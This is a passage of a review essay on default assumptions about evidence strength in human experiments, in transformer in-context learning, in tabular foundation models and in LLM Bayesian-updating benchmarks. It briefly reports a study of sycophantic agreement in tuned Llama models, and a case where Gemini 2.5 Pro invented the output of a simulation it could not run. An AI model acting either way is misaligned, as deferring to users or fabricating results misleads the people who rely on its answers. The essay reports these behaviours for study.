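Two further experiments tried to change people's defaults and attention directly. In one, participants answered extra comprehension questions about persistence and described a persistent and a short-lived process from their own lives. They became more sensitive to persistence and less sensitive to the size of the shock, as expected if the two compete for attention.

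The other used one question with two wordings. Participants in the inference survey said what they expected profits to be "on average", and those in the forecasting survey said what they expected "in the long run". Both wordings have the same correct answer, since this month's shock eventually fades. But the answers implied a default persistence of 0.1 with the first wording and 0.9 with the second.

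This is good evidence that how a question is asked can determine which default people use. It is much weaker evidence that the defaults come from experience, because the researchers didn't control anyone's experience. They did ask participants whether each task brought to mind something more like coin flips or company profits. Inference reminded people of coins and forecasting reminded them of firms, which fits the theory. However, coin flips have no persistence, while the estimated default in the main inference task was 0.6. The default fell to 0.1 for the question about averages, so people don't seem to carry one fixed number into every inference problem.

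### One rule for a whole category

In 2008, Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer proposed an older theory of carry-over in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*. They suggested that people group situations into categories and use one rule of inference for everything in a category. Their example is a shampoo advertised with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle". The shampoo contained some silk, but a company spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. "Silky" is useful information about hair, and people who group hair and shampoo together give "silk" the same favourable meaning in both.

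In the model, a coarse thinker's reaction to a message is an average of the correct reactions across the category:

> reaction = p × correct reaction in this situation + (1 − p) × correct reaction in the other situation

Here p is this situation's share of all the cases in the category. Suppose the new situation makes up 20% of the category and a familiar one makes up the rest. If a message should raise someone's rating of a product by 10 points in the familiar situation and by nothing in the new one, the coarse thinker raises it by 8 points in the new one. If the message should instead raise the rating by 10 points in the new situation and by nothing in the familiar one, the coarse thinker raises it by only 2 in the new one. Overreaction and underreaction therefore have the same cause, and both get worse as the new situation becomes rarer relative to the familiar one.

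The formula looks like the earlier ones, with the familiar situation supplying the default. But the people in this model aren't uncertain about anything. They know they are buying shampoo and can read the label. Reading more carefully wouldn't help them, though it should help someone whose estimate of the evidence is noisy.

A message can also change the category people use to interpret evidence, which can have a larger effect than transferring a rule within a category. Unlike a wrong default strength, a wrong category can make people change their opinion in the wrong direction. For example, many customers knew that the car rental company Avis was smaller than Hertz. Being second is a bad sign if people see a company as a loser, but a good sign if they see it as an underdog. The slogan "We are number two. We try harder" encouraged people to see Avis as an underdog.

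Mullainathan and colleagues support their assumptions with earlier psychology experiments. Krueger and Clement (1994) asked people to estimate average temperatures on 48 days of the year. They underestimated the difference between two days in the same month, such as 12 and 20 August, and overestimated the difference between days in neighbouring months, such as 25 August and 2 September. Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto (1994) found that people preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill" even after learning that it was irrelevant. Perhaps "alpine" had been a sign of quality in other things they had bought, such as skis. Both results are consistent with carry-over but don't show it, because neither experiment gave people a rule in one situation and tested it in another.

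People don't transfer a rule to everything that looks similar. In the card experiment, nearly everyone ignored the card when the two decks were identical. Whether people transfer a rule may depend on how obvious it is that the rule no longer applies.

More recent evidence comes from how share prices react to earnings announcements, which Graeber, Roth and Sammon (2026) studied in *Coarse categories in a complex world*. Returns were more sensitive to the size of an earnings surprise in the ranges where surprises had historically been more common. Investors may have learned to distinguish between the sizes they often see but treat unfamiliar ones as much the same. Here too, the role of experience is an inference from market history, since no experimenter decided what investors would see.

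### Beliefs about how uniform things are

The philosopher John Stuart Mill asked in 1843 why a single instance is sometimes enough for a firm conclusion about the rest, while in other cases a huge number of instances is not. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) answered in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that when people see one example of something new, how far they generalize depends largely on how uniform they believe that kind of thing to be.

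A standard Bayesian model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose someone's first guess is that half of a newly discovered species is blue. If the person then sees n members of the species and all are blue, the new estimate is

> (k/2 + n) / (k + n)

where k is how many observations the first guess is worth. A person who believes that species are nearly always one colour should have a very small k, because a single bird will almost settle the matter. If k is 0.1, one blue bird raises the estimate from 50% to 95%. A person who expects plenty of variety should have a larger k. If it is 10, one blue bird raises the estimate to 55%, and even twenty raise it only to 83%. Both people start at 50%, so they agree about what is likely to be true and differ only in how far the evidence should move them.

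Nisbett and colleagues asked 46 students to imagine exploring a remote island. The students read about 1, 3 or 20 examples of something, all with the same property, and estimated what percentage of the population shared it. After one sample of a rare element that burned with a green flame, the most common estimate was 100%. The students were almost as ready to generalise about an islander's skin colour, but much less ready to generalise about his obesity or about a bird's colour or nesting place. On average, they generalised more from one example of the element or of skin colour than from 20 examples of the more variable properties.

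The students' explanations match this pattern. Most of them justified their answers about the element by saying it was uniform, and their answers about obesity by saying people vary. Among students answering the same question, those who mentioned uniformity gave higher estimates. More examples made a clear difference only for obesity, with a weaker tendency for the birds' colour. The experiment didn't trace where these assumptions came from, but 85% of the students had never taken a statistics course at college, so they had probably learned them from everyday life or school science.

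A second experiment changed the assumption but not the evidence. It built on work by Quattrone and Jones (1980), who showed Princeton and Rutgers students a video of a man making a choice, such as between rock and classical music. Viewers generalised more from his choice if they believed he attended the other university. People know how varied their own group is, and may assume that other groups vary less.

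Nisbett and colleagues repeated this with 115 University of Michigan students and found a difference of about the same size, though the smaller sample made it statistically weak. They first asked some of the students to list the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in the video. Making these lists led students to generalise more from the same videos, and most of the increase was in judgments about their own university. The lists contained no information about music or any of the other choices, so they must have affected how representative one student seemed.

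Nisbett and colleagues also describe an experiment by Silka (1981) that comes closer to showing carry-over. Participants looked at a set of numbers that supposedly measured several people's mental health. Some had to remember the average and others had to remember the range. A week later, they saw a new value and judged how much change it represented. Those who had remembered the average were more likely to see a real change. They had probably remembered less about how much such numbers vary, and so treated an ordinary fluctuation as strong evidence.

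Reminding people about chance can also make them less accurate. In a third experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, 157 students advised a boy who was choosing between two colleges. His friends liked one college and complained about the other, but he had the opposite impression after spending a day at each. In one version, 74% of students told him to follow his own impression. In another, he had picked what to visit at random from a long list, and only 56% told him to do so. Random selection made his impression better evidence, but it also made it more obvious that he had seen only a small sample.

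When other students compared the two versions side by side, they mostly recognised that the random visits were better evidence. People may often be able to rank two pieces of evidence but have little idea how much weight to give either one alone, which is when a default would matter most.

The idea that some outcomes vary by chance seems to develop in childhood. Piaget and Inhelder showed children a spinner with eight colours and secretly used a magnet to make it stop on the same colour repeatedly. Children under about seven did not find this strange, and might explain that the pointer "got tired". Between seven and ten, they came to understand that single spins are unpredictable and that a long series of spins is more informative. The experiment doesn't show how much of this change came from experience and how much from general mental development.

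### Changing the task after training

Experiments on perception can control what people learn before the task changes. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020), participants used a mouse to catch a hidden octopus on a screen. They could judge its position from eight dots scattered around it, which the instructions called tentacles. After every guess, they saw where the octopus had been, so they could also learn where it usually hid. A white octopus and a black one usually hid in different places, and one strayed further than the other.

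The best guess is a weighted average of the centre of the dots and the centre of the octopus's usual area. If the dots have a standard deviation of σ_d and the octopus's positions have a standard deviation of σ_p, the correct weight on the dots is

> σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_d² / 8)

For three blocks of 300 trials, the dots were either tightly clustered or moderately spread. In the last two blocks, some trials had dots twice as spread out as the moderate ones. Someone who had learned how far each octopus strays, and could see that the new dots were more scattered, should have given them less weight immediately. Psychologists call this immediate adjustment "Bayesian transfer". For the octopus that strayed further, the correct weight falls from 0.85 for the moderate dots to 0.58 for the new ones. Someone who had only memorised a response to each familiar combination would have to learn a new response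 from feedback.

The 26 participants in the first experiment showed little sign of it. They gave the new dots slightly less weight than the moderate ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they gave both far more weight than they should have. They seemed to treat the new, less reliable dots much like the least reliable ones they already knew.

In a second experiment, 12 people read in the instructions that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area while the other "moves quite a bit". These participants did give the new dots significantly less weight than the moderate ones, though still too much. Although the hint was about the octopuses rather than the dots, Kiryakova and colleagues suggest that it may have left people with less to work out and so more attention for the rest of the task.

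Carry-over from training can't explain why people in the first experiment trusted the new dots so much. In a third experiment, 12 people saw all three kinds of dots from the beginning, and they also relied far too much on the scattered ones. But they distinguished clearly between the moderate and the most scattered dots, so carry-over may explain why people in the first experiment treated the two alike. Even that is uncertain, because when all the weights are too high, the differences between them are small and hard to detect.

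The researchers' best explanation for the excess weight is that people considered only their own error in finding the centre of the dots. They could locate it quite precisely, but seem to have forgotten that the dots' centre could be some way from the octopus. A model that included this mistake fitted the answers better than one with correct weights, but people relied on the dots even more than it predicted.

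The instructions may also have mattered. In an earlier experiment by Bejjanki, Knill and Aslin (2016), which used the same amounts of scatter, people came much closer to the correct weights. Participants in that experiment were told that the dots were other people's guesses about the location of a bucket at a fairground. Kiryakova and colleagues suggest that people may trust the dots less when they are described as guesses than when they are described as tentacles. If so, participants brought defaults from outside the laboratory, and the description of the dots determined which one they used. Nobody has tested this by changing the description alone.

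People can do better when there is less to learn. Sato and Kording (2014) trained participants with one distribution of target positions and two cues, one more reliable than the other. They then changed the distribution and showed it with only one of the cues. When the other cue returned, participants immediately weighted it differently, without any feedback. They had combined what they learned about the new distribution with what they already knew about the cue. The third experiment on the octopus task suggests that tracking two distributions at once is difficult, since its participants didn't learn the narrower distribution properly despite having feedback throughout.

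### How far feedback corrects a wrong assumption

People can keep relying on a wrong default long after a new task begins, even with frequent feedback. Participants in the octopus experiments saw the correct position after nearly every guess. In the first two experiments, they gradually gave less weight to the moderately spread dots, but they still gave them far too much in the fifth block, after more than a thousand trials. The weight they gave the newly introduced dots didn't fall at all over the roughly 200 trials in which those dots appeared.

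Base-rate neglect can also persist despite feedback. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023) gave people a standard updating problem and then let them accumulate feedback that could have shown them how to do better, but their mistakes persisted. Base-rate neglect is a different error from assuming the wrong strength of evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that a wrong default strength survives feedback. It does show that people can keep solving a problem the wrong way even when they have the information to correct their approach.

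How long people keep a wrong assumption also depends on the direction of the error. Kiryakova and colleagues cite an experiment by Berniker, Voss and Kording (2010) in which the scatter of a hidden target's positions changed partway through. People took longer to adjust when the scatter decreased than when it increased.

Even an ideal learner would have this difficulty, so it isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. Suppose the positions follow a bell curve and the wide scatter has 2.5 times the standard deviation of the narrow one. A target three narrow standard deviations from the centre is more than 17 times as probable under the wide scatter, so someone who expects too little noise can quickly discover the mistake. The strongest evidence for the narrow scatter is a target exactly in the centre, which is only 2.5 times as probable under the narrow scatter as under the wide one. Someone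 who expects too much noise will therefore need more observations to discover the mistake, even if they draw the right conclusion from each one.

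## How pretraining builds in an assumption about noise

Researchers usually have to guess which experiences gave a person a default assumption about noise. An AI model's experience is its training data, which researchers can create themselves for small models. They can train a model on tasks with one noise level, give it a task with another, and calculate how far off its answers should be if it still assumes the first level.

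### From predicting data to Bayes' rule

A model that learns by prediction needs something equivalent to Bayes' rule to predict well across many tasks, even though nobody programs the rule into it. Suppose the training data are sequences of coin tosses, half from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, with no labels to show which is which. The model assigns a probability to heads on each toss, based on the earlier tosses in the sequence. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. It can minimise its average penalty only by matching the true frequency of heads after those earlier tosses.

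Fair coins begin with two heads 25% of the time, and biased coins 81% of the time. Fair coins begin with three heads 12.5% of the time, and biased coins 72.9% of the time. After two heads, the next toss is heads in (12.5 + 72.9)/(25 + 81) of cases, or 81%, and a well-trained model will give that answer. A Bayesian who knew about the two coins would raise the probability of the biased one from 50% to 76%, weight each coin's chance of heads by its new probability, and also get 81%.

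The same reasoning works for any mixture of tasks:

> best prediction = sum over tasks of (probability of the task given the examples) × (prediction for that task)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. If the penalty is squared error, the best prediction is the average of that distribution.

The model also learns how strong the evidence is in its training data. In that data, a head is 1.8 times as probable from the biased coin as from the fair one, so each head multiplies the odds of "biased" by 1.8. Suppose someone uses the model in a game where the biased coin lands heads only 60% of the time. Each head should now multiply the odds by 1.2, but the model still responds as if the multiplier were 1.8.

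*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The researchers suggested that this ability comes from predicting long documents. A biography keeps to one underlying pattern, which they call a concept, and a model has to infer the concept to predict later words. The examples in a prompt likewise serve as evidence about the concept they share.

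A list of unrelated people doesn't look much like a biography, so prompts are unusual compared with the training data. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still reach the best possible predictions as the number of examples grows, provided the examples' evidence for the right concept outweighs the error caused by the odd format. The proof also assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that this distribution includes the right concept.

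Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, dropped the assumption of perfect learning and gave guarantees for a finite number of examples. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. But if the right task isn't in the training mixture, a purely Bayesian model can at best settle on the closest tasks it has.

Bayesian prediction is the goal of training, but a real network can fail to achieve it. *TabCUQ* (2026) lists three possible reasons: the network may be unable to represent the right answer, it may have seen too little training data, or the optimisation may have been imperfect.

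### How the noise level sets the weight of an example

The effect of noise is easiest to see when each task has a single unknown number, such as how far a patient's blood pressure is from the average. Each example is a noisy measurement of it. Across the training tasks, the number has a mean of zero and a variance of t², and the measurement noise has a variance of s². If both follow bell curves, the best guess after n examples is

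> best guess = sample mean × n·t² / (n·t² + s²)

This is the shrinkage formula again, applied to the unknown number itself. The noise variance from training plays the part of the default strength.

A model trained with t² = s² = 1 gives the mean of four examples a weight of 4/5, or 0.80. If the noise variance s² is 9 in a new task, the right weight is 4/13, or 0.31. A measurement's log likelihood ratio between two possible values of the unknown number is inversely proportional to s², so the model treats each measurement as nine times as strong as it is.

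| Examples | Model's weight | Right weight | Model's average squared error | Lowest possible error | Error the model expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With fewer than seven examples, this model has an average squared error above 1, which is what a model would get by ignoring the examples and always answering zero.

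The model's guesses improve with more examples, and by 100 they are nearly as good as possible. But the model is still overconfident at that point. Its actual squared error is about nine times the error it predicts, and no number of further examples will fix this. Someone who checked only the accuracy of its guesses would probably conclude that it had adapted to the new task.

The opposite mistake does less harm but also persists. If the new task has no noise, the model's squared error after n examples is 1/(n + 1)², while its predicted squared error is 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples, its guesses are typically off by 0.01, but its predicted error is 0.1. More examples make the model more underconfident because its errors shrink faster than its uncertainty.

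### Training on several noise levels

A model can allow for more than one noise level. Suppose half of the training tasks have a noise variance of 1 and half have a variance of 9, again without labels. The model will predict best if it uses the scatter of the examples to estimate which variance applies. The table shows the Bayesian answer for two sets of examples with the same mean.

| Examples | Sample mean | Probability that the noise variance is 9 | Weight on the mean | Best guess |
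| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2, 1.8, 2.2, 2.8 | 2 | 10% | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| −1, 1, 3, 5 | 2 | Over 99% | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The model trained only on a noise variance of 1 would answer 1.60 both times.

But a single example has no scatter. If the model sees only one measurement, with a value of 1, the Bayesian weight is 0.36, between the 0.50 that suits the quiet tasks and the 0.10 that suits the noisy ones. This weight depends heavily on how common each kind of task was in training. And if the real noise variance is 25, the model can at most infer from the scatter that the variance is 9, so it gives four examples a weight of 0.31 instead of the correct 0.14. Mixed training still leaves the model with an assumption, but it is now about which noise levels exist and how common they are.

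Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, tested this on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The task was linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of several inputs plus noise. They trained one transformer on tasks with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, and two others on one level each. The transformers trained on a single level did nearly as well as possible on that level and worse on the other. The one trained on both did nearly as well as possible on both. With 20 examples, it also beat every version of ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks its estimates by a fixed amount.

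Bai and colleagues also proved that a transformer can adapt in this way by fitting several ridge regressions, testing each on examples it has set aside, and using the one that predicts best. The proof covers only what the architecture can do, so trained transformers may do something else.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) reports similar adaptation across a continuous range of noise levels, a harder case than two levels. It compares simplified transformers with regression methods, some of which estimate the noise explicitly. The transformers' advantage became clear as the range of noise widened.

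### How varied the training tasks are

The coin example suggests that a model should treat its training tasks as the only ones that exist. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that a transformer does this only when it has few training tasks. Each task was a set of eight regression coefficients. They drew a fixed collection of tasks, trained a transformer on it, and tested the transformer on coefficients outside the collection.

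With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian who believed that only its training tasks existed. It did very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks increased, it began to do much better on new ones than such a Bayesian would. The effect of training on more data from the same tasks reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, it pushed the transformer towards treating those tasks as the only possibilities, and above it, towards ridge regression, which is the best method if the coefficients can be any values drawn from a bell curve.

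So the transformer trained on many tasks behaved as if it had a smoother and broader prior over hypotheses than its training mixture, which is what it needed for new tasks. It wasn't exactly Bayesian under that mixture, since memorising the tasks would have given it a slightly lower training loss.

The researchers gave the training and test tasks the same noise variance, normally 0.25. That variance determines how much the best ridge regression shrinks its estimates and how quickly the memorising Bayesian rules tasks out. If one task's squared errors on the examples add up to 1 more than another's, the first becomes 7.4 times less probable relative to the second when the variance is 0.25, but only 1.25 times less probable when it is 2.25. Training on thousands of different coefficients with the same noise variance gives a model no practice in telling low noise from high noise, so I expect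 it to learn this only if the noise varies too, as it did in the experiment by Bai and colleagues.

The shape of the noise may matter less than its amount. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) studied simplified models and small transformers. Replacing bell-curve noise with uniform noise hardly changed a simplified model's error, but making the relationship between inputs and outputs non-linear increased it a lot.

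The training mixture also affects how many examples a model needs to identify an unusual task. In the earlier case of a single unknown number, suppose the noise variance is 9 and the true value is 6. If training values followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, values near 6 were about 66 million times rarer than values near 0. Each example adds 2 on average to the log likelihood ratio for 6 over 0, so the model needs about nine examples before it assigns them equal probability. If training values instead followed a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails and so makes extreme values less rare, 6 was only 169 times rarer than 0, and about three examples are enough.

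Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, developed a general theory of this effect and found a trade-off. Heavy tails make it easier for a model to identify the right task when the new tasks differ from the old ones, but harder to learn from a limited training set, which will contain few of the extreme tasks. Experiments on randomly fluctuating processes supported both predictions. If the theory also applies to noise levels, which is an extrapolation, a model that occasionally saw very noisy tasks in training should be quicker to recognise one later.

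### Models whose designers choose the noise

Tabular foundation models predict missing entries in a table, such as whether a loan applicant will default, from the other rows. The best-known are the TabPFN models. Their designers write a program that generates random datasets, then pretrain a transformer to fill in the gaps. A user can then give the transformer a real table as context and get predictions without further training. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies the two latest versions to energetic materials in this way, although they were pretrained only on synthetic data.

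The program usually builds each dataset from a random network of variables, in which every variable depends on a few others plus some independent noise. The designers choose the program's settings, which determine the noise in the model's training data.

There is good evidence that these choices matter. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) changed only the synthetic tasks and kept the architecture, optimiser and computing budget fixed. Accuracy and robustness on real tables improved, especially on irregular data. The researchers argue that the usual synthetic data are too well-behaved. The latest version of TabPFN, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), added more realistic examples of grouped data, where the rows to predict come from a group the model hasn't seen, such as a new hospital. It did better than its predecessor on real grouped data, though its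 architecture had also changed.

In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when data violate the noise assumption. They generated tables from physical equations, some with about 10% noise and others with none, and asked each model for ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. With noisy data, about 80% of the ranges contained it. Without noise, the share rose towards 100% as the tables grew, and it was already close to 100% at 200 rows for the two TabPFN models tested for this. The ranges were shrinking more slowly than the errors, as in the single-number example without noise.

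TabPFN-3's predictions had the best average rank in nearly every comparison, so a user who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Tenachi and colleagues are cautious about its cause. Another model, TabICLv2, also learned from synthetic data with noise on every variable but showed the problem only mildly. Part of the problem may come from how the models process their inputs or combine several predictions.

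Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an older version, TabPFN-2.5, in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*. They compared it with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the noise level separately for each dataset. The results below are for a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, with 400 rows of data. All figures are in standard deviations of the quantity being predicted.

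| Noise | Method | Typical error | Width of 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | Gaussian process | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| 0.005 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.013 | 0.082 |
| 0.05 | Gaussian process | 0.055 | 0.212 |
| 0.05 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.057 | 0.224 |

If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% range should be about 3.9 times as wide as the typical error. Three of the four rows fit this almost exactly. The exception is TabPFN-2.5 with very little noise, where the range is 6.3 times as wide as the typical error. Its error there was also nearly twice that of the Gaussian process. On some other formulas, TabPFN-2.5 was much more accurate than the Gaussian process, whose default assumptions suited those formulas badly.

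A range can be too wide for reasons other than a wrong noise assumption. In *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026) used TabPFN-3's 95% ranges to estimate the underlying average outcome, and the ranges contained it 99% of the time in stress tests. But these ranges are meant to contain a new observation, which includes noise that the average doesn't have. The test on noiseless equations avoids this problem because an observation there equals the underlying value.

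The models look much more robust to wrong labels, another kind of noise. In *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical evaluation, the model nearly matched the best possible classifier with 30% of the labels corrupted, given at least 5,000 examples. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that flipping up to 35% of labels did not reduce the model's ability to rank cases.

Classification and ranking are weaker tests of evidence weighting than they seem. If 30% of labels flip at random, a case's chance of a positive label falls from 90% to 66%, or rises from 10% to 34%. The two cases keep their order, and each stays on its original side of 50%. A model could therefore classify and rank perfectly while being badly wrong about how much each label should count.

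### Models trained on human text

Nobody chose the noise level for a language model. Its training text contains careful measurements, rumours, exam questions and advertisements, with no list of how reliable each one was. The Bayesian argument suggests that the model should learn some mixture of evidence strengths from this text, but doesn't specify the mixture. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models broadly follow Bayes' rule when given coin flips, and that most deviations come from poor starting beliefs.

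One conjecture is that text makes evidence look stronger than it usually is, because people tend to write about observations that turned out to matter. A detective story seldom mentions a footprint that has nothing to do with the crime. Text also contains many warnings about weak evidence, so its net effect could be to make evidence look either stronger or weaker than it usually is.

Models trained on the same text may not share a default assumption about noise. A theoretical analysis, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), finds that larger models attend to more features of the examples, including noisy ones, so noise in a prompt can disturb them more. In the theory, this difference appears only when both the pretraining data and the prompt contain noise.

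The Bayesian argument also applies only to pretraining. Most language models that people use have since gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and often rewards them for good answers. Rewarding right answers does much less to teach a model how strong evidence is than penalizing its stated probabilities does. Suppose a model starts at even odds, weighs all the evidence and names the more likely of two hypotheses. If it triples the log likelihood ratio of every piece of evidence, it will be far too confident, but it will name the same hypothesis and get the same reward. It loses reward only if it misjudges the strength of some evidence relative to the rest, and then only when the evidence conflicts.

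This shows that post-training could distort a model's default strength, and comparisons of models before and after post-training hint at whether it does. The most relevant comparison is in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which examines why models agree with a user's stated opinion. It compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only had pretraining, with the version tuned to follow instructions. Both contain attention heads (small components that move information between words) that carry the user's opinion forward, so post-training didn't create the mechanism. But the ten strongest of these heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. The heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same effect in both.

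The doubling probably exaggerates the change, because picking the ten strongest heads in the tuned model favours those that happened to grow. Across all the heads that carry opinions, the fitted increase was about a third. It still looks as if tuning changed how much one kind of evidence counts and changed little of what the model knows. But an opinion is a report from a source, and a model might learn to defer to users without changing how it treats a test result or a measurement.

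Post-training also seems to reduce the number of examples a model needs. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the same two versions of Llama sorted customers' banking questions into categories. The base model performed close to chance with one to five examples per category and improved somewhat between 50 and 70, while the tuned model did much better throughout. The tuned model may give each example more weight. A simpler explanation is that it needs fewer examples to identify the task.

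A third comparison concerns the prior over hypotheses, not the default strength. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models know about real-world statistics. In every family, tuned models did at least as well as their base versions, although all of them did poorly. None of these comparisons gave base and tuned models evidence of known strength and measured how much each one updated, so the effect of post-training on default strength remains a conjecture.

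## How language models weigh evidence of known strength

In some tasks, the prompt gives the exact probability of each observation under each hypothesis. The model then doesn't need a default assumption about how strong the evidence is, and anyone can calculate the correct update. If the model still updates by the wrong amount, it must have misused the information in the prompt.

### Invented proteins

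Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built a task of this kind called ProteinWorld. Each test uses a newly generated world of eight fictional proteins. Each protein has eight hidden attributes, and the values of each attribute follow a randomly generated distribution. The prompt gives the model these distributions and a starting probability for each protein. The model then runs six experiments on an unidentified protein and, after each result, states how likely it is to be each of the eight. Because every world is new, the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

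The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two sizes of Gemma 4 (26B and 31B) and Qwen 3.6 35B. (32B means 32 billion parameters.) Anyone can download these models, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026. At first the models had to give their probabilities straight away, without writing out any reasoning.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the model's:

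> divergence = sum over proteins of (correct probability) × log(correct probability / model's probability)

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It becomes very large if the model assigns almost no probability to a protein that is still plausible given the evidence.

In a small example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement gave these results for Gemma 4 31B:

| Protein | Correct probability | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
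| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xylocorein | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The divergence is 0.32 without reasoning and 0 with it. Without reasoning, the model correctly ruled out two proteins and identified the most likely one. But it updated as if the measurement's likelihood ratio between Xylocorein and Nebulase were 1.8, when the actual ratio was 29. On a log scale, it treated the evidence as about a sixth as strong as it was.

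Without reasoning, the average divergence grew large after only a few experiments for all five models. The older models did no better than guessing, while the newer ones often identified the most likely protein but gave it sometimes too much probability and sometimes too little.

With reasoning, the three newer models had divergences close to zero however many experiments they had run. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing the calculation. The models also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of words, so their accuracy took a lot of computation.

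Filbry and colleagues also used 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal. There is no agreed table of probabilities for real animals, so they asked the model how likely each answer would be for each animal, then calculated the probabilities it should assign to the animals given those judgments. A model could be wrong about whether otters swim and still score perfectly, as long as its final probabilities were consistent with that mistake. Again, the models were inconsistent without reasoning and much more consistent with it. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

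Bad updates also led to worse experiments, since a model chooses its next experiment using its current beliefs. In both tasks, a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments finished with over 30 percentage points more probability on the right answer than any model did without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched that agent in the protein task.

These comparisons assume that the numbers a model states behave like probabilities. The researchers checked this with 30 sets of related questions about future events. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers often contradicted each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, even though the second outcome includes the first. Within a single conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of the sets for Gemini and to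 one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model's stated beliefs therefore seem coherent enough to test within one conversation, but a belief from one conversation is a poor starting point for an update in another.

### When no formula gives the answer

ProteinWorld also has a hard version, in which the attributes depend on each other in complicated ways and the experiments are noisy. No formula gives the correct probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers in one example with four proteins and two experiments:

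| Protein | Correct probability | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| **Divergence** | 0 | 1.07 | 4.89 | 0.001 |

(The divergence of 4.89 depends on replacing the model's zeros with one in a million, as Filbry and colleagues do to avoid an infinite score.)

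The model set up the problem correctly every time and recognised that it needed a simulation. When it couldn't run code, it described a simulation anyway and made up the output. Gemma 4 31B didn't do this, so the behaviour isn't common to all reasoning models.

When told not to simulate, Gemini reasoned mostly from the average value of each attribute. Two proteins usually had the wrong sign on one attribute, so Gemini gave them zero probability. But the experiment's result was partly random, so either protein could still have produced it, and together they should have kept 42% of the probability. By ignoring the noise, Gemini treated moderate evidence as conclusive. This mistake is particularly bad early on, because no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

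With access to code, the model drew a million random samples per protein and came very close to the correct answer.

### Stated reliability in current models

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna on 2,976 problems. In each problem, two sources make three reports each about a hidden fact, and any single report is correct 65% of the time. Reports from the same source may share errors. Three agreeing reports from one source provide three times as much evidence as one if their errors are independent, but only as much as one if the second and third are copies of the first. The prompt states the degree of dependence and everything else needed to calculate the answer.

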